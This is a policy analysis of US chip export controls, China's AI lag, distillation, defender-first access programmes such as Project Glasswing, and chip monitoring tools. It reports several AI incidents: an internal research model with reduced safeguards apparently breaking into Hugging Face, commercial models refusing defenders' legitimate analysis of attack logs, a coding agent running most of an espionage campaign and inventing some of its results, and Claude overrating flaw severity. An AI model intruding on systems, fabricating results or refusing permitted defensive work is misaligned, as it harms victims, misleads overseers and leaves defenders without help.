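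The 14-month lag behind GPT-4 is the longest on record, but OpenAI's earlier start probably explains much of it. OpenAI released GPT-4 five months after the first chip controls. The controls were at their weakest then, because Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's powerful H800 for the next seven months.

Other factors make the measured lag shorter than the real one. Developers can tune a model for well-known benchmarks, and the larger lags on private tests suggest that open-weight developers do this more. They can also distill American models, which may improve scores more than general ability.

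American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the similarly capable Fable 5 wasn't released to the public until June. Measuring from public release would therefore understate Anthropic's lead by more than three months, although Chinese companies also use their models internally before releasing them. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. If the two companies keep withholding their best models, Chinese developers could fall further behind the frontier even while appearing to catch up.

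Isolating the effect of the controls would ideally mean comparing two groups of developers with the same money, talent and starting date, only one of which faced restrictions, but no such pair exists. European developers can buy American chips freely, but they make a poor comparison group. In May 2025 the French company Mistral released Medium 3, which scored 135 on the ECI, eight days after Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 139. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly and Medium 3 was not meant to be a giant model, but free access to chips clearly did not put Mistral far ahead of a restricted rival.

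A researcher could instead compare Chinese developers with each other. If a new rule cuts off some companies' chips while others have large stockpiles, the first group's releases should slow relative to the second's. The researcher would need to know how many chips each company has, which Chinese companies rarely disclose, and allow for the months between obtaining chips and releasing a model. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

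The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from Moonshot, a restricted developer. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. That would delay its next major model by at least six months and the one after by at least a year. This is a company's expectation about a complete cut-off that has not happened, so it does not measure the delay the controls have caused so far.

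A rough calculation can help with that. Epoch finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold. A developer that keeps up with both trends can do 15 times as much each year (6 × 2.5). If a control divides its compute by k, then

delay in months = 12 × ln(k) ÷ ln(15)

By the estimate in the previous section, the controls kept out between a third and a half of the compute that would otherwise have been in China by the end of 2025. That makes k between 1.5 and 2, and the delay about two to three months. If Chinese developers could use rented chips abroad as effectively as chips in China, the delay would fall to between zero and a little over one month.

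The calculation assumes that only compute holds Chinese developers back and that they benefit fully from better algorithms. If their effective compute grew half as fast, at 7.5-fold a year, the delay would be about two and a half to four months. Across the two cases, the controls would account for about a quarter to three-fifths of a seven-month lag in 2025, or less if rented chips were a good replacement. The controls could have a larger effect in 2026 because China's shortfall in Nvidia chips has grown.

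### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether a company with a tenth of its rival's compute can compensate by using it more efficiently. An efficiency gain helps the company with less compute catch up only if its rival cannot benefit as much.

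Restricted developers could try to catch up by inventing better methods faster than the leaders. A shortage of compute encourages this, and DeepSeek has produced several influential ideas for saving compute. A company with small training runs can also take more risks on untested methods, since a failed run wastes less compute. But most of an AI company's compute goes on experiments, so a company with more compute can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, also bring larger gains in larger training runs. Epoch concludes that companies with less compute are unlikely to out-invent their rivals.

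Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. However, copying takes time even when the method is public. If a new training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to advance. American companies can also copy Chinese ideas, and open-weight models make that particularly easy.

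Distillation is the most promising route, because the leader has already paid for the model that supplies the answers. The best-documented example is DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into smaller Qwen models. These are their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
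| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each piece of text, and R1 has many more in total. The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability, but the smallest model lost more than half of it.

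Epoch estimates that distillation cut the training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score severalfold. On MATH, a mathematics test, it cut the compute more than a hundredfold in some comparisons. This large difference suggests that the savings depend partly on the test. Broader evidence suggests smaller gains. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data. Distillation was only one of the methods used, so it must account for less than the full saving in data.

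Distillation also has limits that better data cannot remove. Models usually learn to reason across many kinds of task through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A developer that distills another model still has to build the tasks and pay for this training. No one can distill a model before its owner lets people use it. A company that relies on distillation can therefore follow the leader closely but will struggle to overtake it.

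Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but probably does not close it. The measured lag of seven months is compatible with that. By the formula above, a developer with a tenth of the compute and no other difference would be ten months behind. A seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about fivefold, so Chinese developers may have made up roughly half of their disadvantage. If the true lag is closer to the eight to ten months found on private benchmarks, they have made up less.

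### Accusations and countermeasures

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. A year later Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. After Moonshot released K3, the US government accused it of building a "sophisticated internal platform" on American intellectual property. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published a response arguing that the government had recast a technical achievement as theft and stressing the talent of Moonshot's founder, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

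Both accounts could be partly true. The accusers are competitors, but the quantities are large enough to matter. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from its exchanges with Claude. Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American answers.

Distillation may also help explain K3's uneven abilities. The Decoder suggests it could account for K3's weak results on cyber attacks. One plausible reason is that American models refuse many such requests, leaving few answers for K3 to learn from.

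Providers have tightened access. Since 2024, OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its reasoning models from users, which makes their answers less useful for training other models. In 2025 it began asking organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China from using its services, wherever the companies operate.

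These measures have not ended the practice. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (November 2026) reported that Chinese developers were using distillation more widely and that this could undercut the chip controls. A company that had collected 100 billion tokens could lose 96 percent of them and still have enough to repeat an R1-style distillation. A provider may therefore achieve little by only making large-scale collection harder, but it can prevent collection from its best model by withholding that model from the public.

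### Does a lag of months mean failure?

Many observers think China's lag in AI has shrunk or disappeared. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says it fell from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington kept tightening its rules. Another Asia Society commentary, with which it disagrees, supports the controls. After Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the commanding American lead "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

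The critics are right that the controls did not produce a lead of years, but their figures exaggerate how much the lag has shrunk recently. Their starting point, a lag of 12 to 14 months, reflects OpenAI's head start with GPT-4, which Chinese developers would have reduced under almost any policy. Their end point of two or three months fits the Artificial Analysis index but not the ECI or CAISI's tests. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire likewise contrasted the joint government assessment with Moonshot's claim that K3 was comparable to the best American models. According to the WeirdML team's figures, the lag stopped shrinking in early 2025 and has grown since.

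Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu, has said that the gap with American developers may be "widening". Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst quoted in the state newspaper Global Times, expects it to "persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much, an explanation that involves money as well as chips (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

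People who think China has caught up do not necessarily think the controls are useless. Observatorio Global UDLAP reports Fedasiuk's view that the rivalry is becoming a contest over infrastructure. It also says the controls have slowed China's expansion but have not stopped its AI development.

The next year will test access controls better than the last three did. BIS restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, and American companies are also trying to limit distillation. Tao cites a CNBC report that the two together could widen the performance gap through 2027, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. If Chinese developers are still about six months behind at the end of 2027, and American companies have not held back their best models, it will be hard to argue that the new restrictions caused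 much delay. If the lag reaches nine months, researchers will struggle to tell whether losing access to chips or to American models' answers contributed more.

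## What is a delay worth, and whom does it delay?

Chip controls probably delayed Chinese developers by a few months, but the value of a delay depends on what people do with it. Suppose a control keeps a new hacking capability from attackers for six months, and power companies need ten months to protect their networks against it. If the companies start work at once, they are exposed for four months instead of ten. If they wait for the first attacks, they are still exposed for ten months, and the control only makes that period start six months later.

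The companies may also need the restricted model to find their weak points. If the control keeps the model from them for six months too, they can't start any sooner than the attackers and again face ten months of exposure.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its widespread availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was responding to the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Toner argues that because any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce, enforcing a permanent ban would require monitoring more and more people while stopping fewer and fewer of them.

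Toner still supports limited controls, because delaying a capability's spread is one of two ways to lengthen the buffer. The other is to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work. For cyber attacks, Toner suggests using the buffer to help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, to build new defensive tools with the best models, and to plan for recovery after a major attack. Toner offers these suggestions as a sketch rather than expert recommendations.

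*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out more systematically where such measures can help. It traces a harm through five stages, in which a capability is developed, spreads, is used, does its first damage and has wider consequences. Access controls act on the spread, and adaptation acts on everything after it. In one example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal secrets and sell them to a foreign state. The company can hide staff contact details to make the attack harder to attempt (avoidance). It can train staff to spot the emails and let fewer people see sensitive files (defence). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that the stolen files are less useful to the buyer (remedy).

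These measures work whether the criminal stole a model, rented one or downloaded it, and they don't restrict legitimate users. By contrast, Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist but would also hinder scientists working on disease.

Toner admits that adaptation could fail. The buffer may be too short, or a new technique could suddenly make already downloaded models much better at hacking. If AI progress is so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances".

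### Who finds a substitute first?

Commey models a developer deciding whether to publish the weights of a model useful for both attack and defence. If the developer restricts the model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals can try to steal weights, distil the model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers have less skill and money and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders include small companies and volunteer programmers, who often lack the adversaries' resources and can't use illegal routes.

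As in the formula for competing routes, each group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate, λ. Its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). With Commey's starting values, adversaries have the advantage:

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Expected wait | 12.6 months | 17.1 months |
| Chance of a substitute within one year | 61% | 50% |

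To compare access over the whole future, Commey gives later years less weight. With a discount rate of ρ, access t years from now counts for e^(−ρt) as much as access today. An actor that finds a substitute at time T keeps it from then on, so its total access is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging this over all the possible waiting times gives

discounted access time = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster, because access time always rises with λ, the rate of finding substitutes. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders get 1.90, a difference of about two months.

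If the developer published the weights, both groups would get the same maximum of 1/ρ, or 2.86 years. That assumes everyone can use the model immediately, but Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which a small hospital's security team is unlikely to have.

The rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. But restrictions have hampered defenders in at least one serious incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Its team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later found that one of its internal research models, which it had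 been testing with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible for the break-in.

In this case the attacker worked under looser restrictions than the defender. The refusals came from safeguards rather than from a rule about who could have access, and no one knows how often such safeguards obstruct real defensive work. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house when those safeguards block defensive work.

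### Why this does not settle whether to release

The decision depends on more than access time, because the groups would use the capability differently. In Commey's baseline, release would raise the defenders' chance of having the capability after a year from 50 to 100 percent, a larger gain than the adversaries' rise from 61 to 100 percent. But the chance for opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have almost no substitutes, would rise from near zero to 100 percent.

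Suppose that full access lets sophisticated adversaries do as much harm as it lets defenders prevent. The defenders' gain is then 11 percentage points larger than the adversaries'. Under that assumption, release would do more harm than good if full access let opportunistic attackers do more than about a ninth as much harm as defenders could prevent. This leaves out the disadvantage of being unable to recall the weights if release turns out to be a mistake, and the other benefits of open models, such as privacy and competition.

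How quickly each side finds substitutes can also matter less than how useful the capability is to each. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at only 0.5, but the capability is five times as useful to the adversaries. After a year, release still adds slightly more to the adversaries' expected capability (0.68 units) than to the defenders' (0.61).

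Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31 percent, keeping control in 18 percent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities that a policy is right. The share for keeping control rose to 32 percent when Commey widened the ranges and fell to 8 percent when Commey narrowed them.

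The model is more useful for showing where a restriction is likely to do more good than harm. If a state already has an equivalent AI model, withholding another one doesn't reduce the state's capability and may deprive defenders of a tool. A developer therefore can't justify a restriction by pointing to China's hackers if they already have something as good, and would have to justify it by its effect on opportunistic attackers.

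### A head start for selected defenders

A developer can try to combine the benefits of restriction and release by giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later, which Commey calls a defender-first window. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

Let m be the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, s the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t the length of the window in years. The chance that the defenders finish at around time u is proportional to m × e^(−mu), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−su). Multiplying the two and adding up over every moment from zero to t gives

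chance of a head start = m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat adversaries when there is no deadline. The second is the chance that either group finishes before the public release.

With m = 2, which means that deployment takes six months on average, s = 0.95 and a window of half a year, the chance is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52 percent. The table keeps the adversaries' rate at 0.95 and varies the rest:

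| Average time to deploy protection | Half-year window | One-year window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 2 years | 18% | 26% | 34% |
| 5 years | 8% | 12% | 17% |

If defenders need six months to deploy and the window is also six months, doubling the speed of deployment raises their chance of deploying in time to 74 percent, while doubling the window raises it only to 64 percent. Slow defenders have poor odds even if the restriction is permanent, because adversaries will probably find another route first.

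The formula probably overstates the benefit of short windows. It assumes that defenders finish at a constant rate, so some finish in the first week, whereas real projects usually have a minimum duration. If every deployment took exactly seven months, a six-month window would protect nobody. The formula also describes a single typical deployment, so it does not account for how many organisations the developer invited. Even if a window protects every invited bank, the banks outside the programme remain as vulnerable as before.

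### What Glasswing's partners fixed

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, a defender-first programme that gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. The aim was for partners to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of cyber benchmarks, so the head start was substantial.

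Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Mozilla's security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The models had improved, and Mozilla had also become much better at using them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) adds that some of the flaws would help only an attacker who had already compromised another part of the browser, but Mozilla clearly used its early access to make Firefox safer.

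Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteer maintainers, have struggled to keep up with flaw reports. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

By November the backlog was much larger. According to an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, described in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while another 4,866 had gone to maintainers without being marked as fixed. Anthropic had found almost 38,000 possible flaws in total and had not yet reported most of them to anyone. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings in two months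 but only 15 fixes.

The ledger probably understates the repairs. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checks VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard, which listed 629 flaws as fixed, whether or not the maintainers had replied to Anthropic's report. That is 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws reported, compared with 4 percent in the ledger. Neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to criticise a rival source.

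*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded 421 fixes on the same dashboard in early September, 208 more than about eight weeks earlier. At that pace of 26 a week, maintainers would still need more than three years to clear the remaining reports.

Many of those reports may not need a fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5 percent of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 percent of them those ratings. Even if half of the outstanding reports were false alarms, clearing the rest would take about 20 months.

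Checking and fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. It began offering scans to maintainers who wanted them, which gets reports out faster but leaves them more of the checking. Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. Anthropic said in May that business customers had used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

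So far, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly listed flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic. VulnCheck reads this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low count could also mean that the head start worked, since a flaw is much less useful to attackers once most users have installed the fix.

### When a fix helps the attacker

Software users remain vulnerable until they install a fix, and the fix can show attackers where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built each of the Firefox attacks described earlier in under two days, while Firefox updates went out weekly. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

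Their result matters for any defender-first window because others may be able to study each fix that the selected defenders produce. According to Anthropic, the industry's convention is to wait about 45 days after a patch is available before publishing the details of a flaw, so that users have time to update. That wait offers much less protection if an attacker can work out the flaw from the patch in two days. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

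Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then releasing them faster. But secrecy is becoming harder. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) relays a programmer's report that AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, using little more than a rumour of what it concerned.

Something similar happened in October with PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Researchers had found two critical flaws and planned to distribute a fix before announcing them, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *The Hackening* that the embargo broke more than six hours early. One of the researchers had warned a software supplier that something was coming, and the supplier found the flaw on its own that night. It later shipped repaired software ahead of schedule.

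Commey's formula leaves out leaks of this kind. Inviting more defenders protects more systems but also creates more opportunities for a leak, so the best number of participants is probably somewhere between a handful and everyone who asks.

### Is half a year long enough?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. On cyber tasks, that gap was six to seven months in October 2026. Mozilla finished its first large round of repairs in much less time, but it employs its own engineers and can send updates directly to users. Half a year is probably too short for volunteer projects with hundreds of unread reports, or for a water company running equipment that nobody has updated for ten years.

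Many defenders also join late. By the projection in the previous section, Chinese open-weight developers will match Mythos Preview in late December, almost nine months after its announcement. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access. An organisation that joined then would have had less than three months before those developers caught up.

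Defenders can keep using newer models after the buffer ends, and some people argue that a defender with this year's model can always handle an attacker with last year's. Toner thinks this will be true in some cases. It is most plausible for software that a company can scan and update continuously. A better model helps less when the remedy is to replace old machinery or persuade thousands of small organisations to change how they work.

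Access controls account for only part of the buffer, since Chinese developers would probably lag behind even without them. Suppose the buffer lasts seven months with chip controls and would last four and a half without them, in line with the earlier estimate of a two-to-three-month delay. With m = 2 and s = 0.95, the controls raise the defenders' chance of a head start from 45 to 56 percent. This gain is useful to defenders who can act within months, but it shrinks quickly for slower ones. If deployment takes five years on average, the same controls raise the chance from about 6 percent to 8 percent.

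Most defences against biological attacks belong in the slower group. Toner's suggestions include stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Scientists have worked on a universal flu vaccine for decades without finishing one. Even with enormous funding and years of earlier research, the first Covid-19 vaccines were not authorised until about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Manufacturing and distributing billions of doses took much longer.

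Some biological defences could be ready sooner. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen, and governments can require these checks without waiting for new science. Toner gives such screening as another example of what to do during the buffer. A few extra months could matter a good deal to a country about to require these checks, but very little to one that has only just begun to fund an antiviral.

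The buffer for at least one biological risk may already have run out. Toner judged that the buffer had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system, released in February 2025, was "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If open-weight models reached the same level less than a year later, that capability has been widely available since early 2026. Lags on general benchmarks may not apply to biology, and a model's advice doesn't supply the skill or equipment that laboratory work needs. But no plausible access control would have extended that buffer to the five or ten years that a new class of medicine can take.

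Governments therefore have to start the slow work before a dangerous capability appears. Protective equipment and better disease monitoring are also useful against natural outbreaks, so money spent on them is not wasted if the forecast is wrong. A government that starts two years earlier because of a forecast gains far more time than the few months that chip controls have probably added.

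## Can controls keep AI activity visible?

A government can use a delay well only if it knows who is catching up and how fast. Visibility is how much the government can learn about where advanced chips are, who uses them and for what, and how soon it learns of changes. Speed matters because a company can finish a three-month training run on diverted chips long before an annual audit finds the chips missing.

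### Watching a network or cutting someone off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two kinds of power that a state gains when a global network runs through its companies. The state can watch others through the network, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design that lets one guard see every inmate. The state can also cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

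One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected many Iranian banks under American and European pressure, so its records no longer included new payments by those banks. Even the threat of disconnection can drive users away. Russia began building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians were discussing whether to remove it from SWIFT.

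ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025 show the same conflict with chips. Chinese companies had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them legally imported or rented abroad. Washington could in principle ask the sellers and rental providers about those chips, because both depend on American technology. If a ban ended all the rentals and nothing replaced them, Chinese companies would lose more than a third of their compute, but the share Washington could ask about would fall from about half to a quarter. That trade-off is better for a government that wants to limit scale than for one mainly worried about a small weapons project, which would fit easily within the compute Washington couldn't ask about.

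Monitoring AI activity also depends on the threat of cutting off access. A buyer tells BIS who its customers are because it can't get the chips otherwise. If BIS never refused anyone, or if Chinese chips became good enough that a refusal didn't matter, buyers would have little reason to disclose this.

### What each tool can find out

No tool answers every question an authority might have:

| Tool | Where the chips are | Who uses them | What for | How soon |
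|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export notice | Declared destination | Declared buyer | Declared purpose | Before shipment |
| Site inspection | Exact, on the day | Sometimes | Rarely | Months |
| Cloud customer screening | Known to the cloud firm | Yes, unless hidden | Stated purpose | When the account opens |
| Chip location check | Rough area | No | No | Hours or days |
| Monitoring of a hosted model | Known to the provider | Account holder | In detail | Minutes to weeks |

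The cheapest way to keep chip exports visible is to require an export notice, in which the exporter tells BIS what it is shipping, how much and to whom. For the high-end gaming chips covered since 2023, the notice is due 25 days before the first shipment, which gives BIS time to object. But the notice records only what the exporter declares, and a smuggler with a front company will declare a lawful buyer. BIS can learn more by comparing notices with records that the smuggler doesn't control, such as another country's customs data. A comparison of that kind revealed a $3 billion gap in server shipments from Malaysia to China.

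### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors take a list of serial numbers to a data centre and look for the machines. They don't have to check every server. If a share d of the servers is missing and they pick n at random from the list, then

chance of picking at least one missing server = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the servers are missing, a random sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that inspectors can tell a real server from a fake one, and in the Supermicro case dummy equipment allegedly fooled the auditors. Inspectors would be harder to fool if they switched on each sampled server and checked its chips' electronic IDs.

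Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a bill before Congress would allow "periodic" audits, which operators could prepare for. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, wants random or very short-notice audits, as in nuclear inspections.

Random inspections would stop an operator who has sold chips from borrowing matching servers for the day of the visit, because the operator wouldn't know when to have them ready. They wouldn't catch the operator sooner. Someone who sells chips the day after an annual inspection has twelve months until the next one, and if inspectors come at random, once a year on average, the expected wait is also twelve months.

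Visibility also depends on who does the inspecting. In the first years of the controls, BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed, the Singapore company with the missing chips, but a seller has an interest in finding nothing wrong with a large customer. According to *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026), Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

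### Screening cloud customers

Cloud providers screen customers by asking for their identity, owners, key staff and purpose, and comparing the answers with lists of restricted parties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips by how close they are to working. Screening is easy for one provider but hard across several, because a customer refused by one can split its work among others. One proposed remedy is for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set levels, without looking at the customer's data or code, though providers would still have to share their totals.

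Screening also depends on how far up a customer's chain of ownership a company has to look. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, and in November it suspended the change for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (BIS, 2026) continued the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, exporters can often supply an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. Advanced chips are a partial exception, because the separate rule on Chinese headquarters covers many such subsidiaries.

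Providers can check a customer's stated purpose against its usage. Their billing records already show how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how the chips are connected. Ansari cites software that used signals like these to recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

Even 95 percent accuracy can be too low if the authority is looking for something rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and that the software misclassifies 5 percent of jobs of either kind. It would flag 95 training jobs and 495 others, so only about one flag in six would be right. The flags could help the authority decide whom to ask for more information, but they would be far too unreliable to justify closing an account.

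Electricity use reveals less about a customer, but an authority can sometimes observe it without anyone's cooperation. Training BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 125 American homes. Much larger sites give off enough heat to show up in infrared images. An authority can't tell from power use alone whether a site is training AI or doing something else, such as climate modelling. Still, monitoring power use is one of the few tools that would keep working if China stopped using American chips altogether.

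### Asking a chip where it is

A location check uses the fact that signals take time to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × delay in milliseconds

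If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it look closer.

A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in a device near the server. More often, a smuggler would disconnect the chip. The authority then learns that the chip has stopped responding and where it last responded, but not where it went. Many chips also stop responding for innocent reasons. If 1 percent of a million chips are off for repairs or in storage, a smuggler's 2,000 chips would be hidden among 10,000 others. Location checks are therefore most useful for helping inspectors choose which sites to visit.

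A location check also doesn't show what the chip is doing. Engineers have proposed on-chip meters that would count operations, and one design would use less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors, but Ansari found no working prototypes. Developing them would take an estimated 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Counting from Ansari's April 2026 paper, that would happen between late 2031 and 2034. The H100 already has performance counters, but they are meant for debugging and would be fairly easy to tamper with.

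### What Anthropic saw in 2025

The provider of a hosted model can see far more than a chip seller, because every request passes through its computers. The best-documented example is the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to it. The agent scouted networks, exploited weaknesses, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine and sorted the stolen data. It also invented some of its results, so the operators had to check its work. The targets were in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

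By Anthropic's account, the agent made thousands of requests at the peak of the attack, often several per second. During the ten days the company spent working out the extent of the operation, it closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Anthropic learned who was probably behind the campaign, what they were doing and whom they were targeting, but not early enough to prevent every break-in.

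Anthropic could see all this only because its restrictions on Chinese users had failed to keep the group out. If the restrictions had worked, the group would have had to use a weaker model, so better restrictions might still have done more good than the monitoring did.

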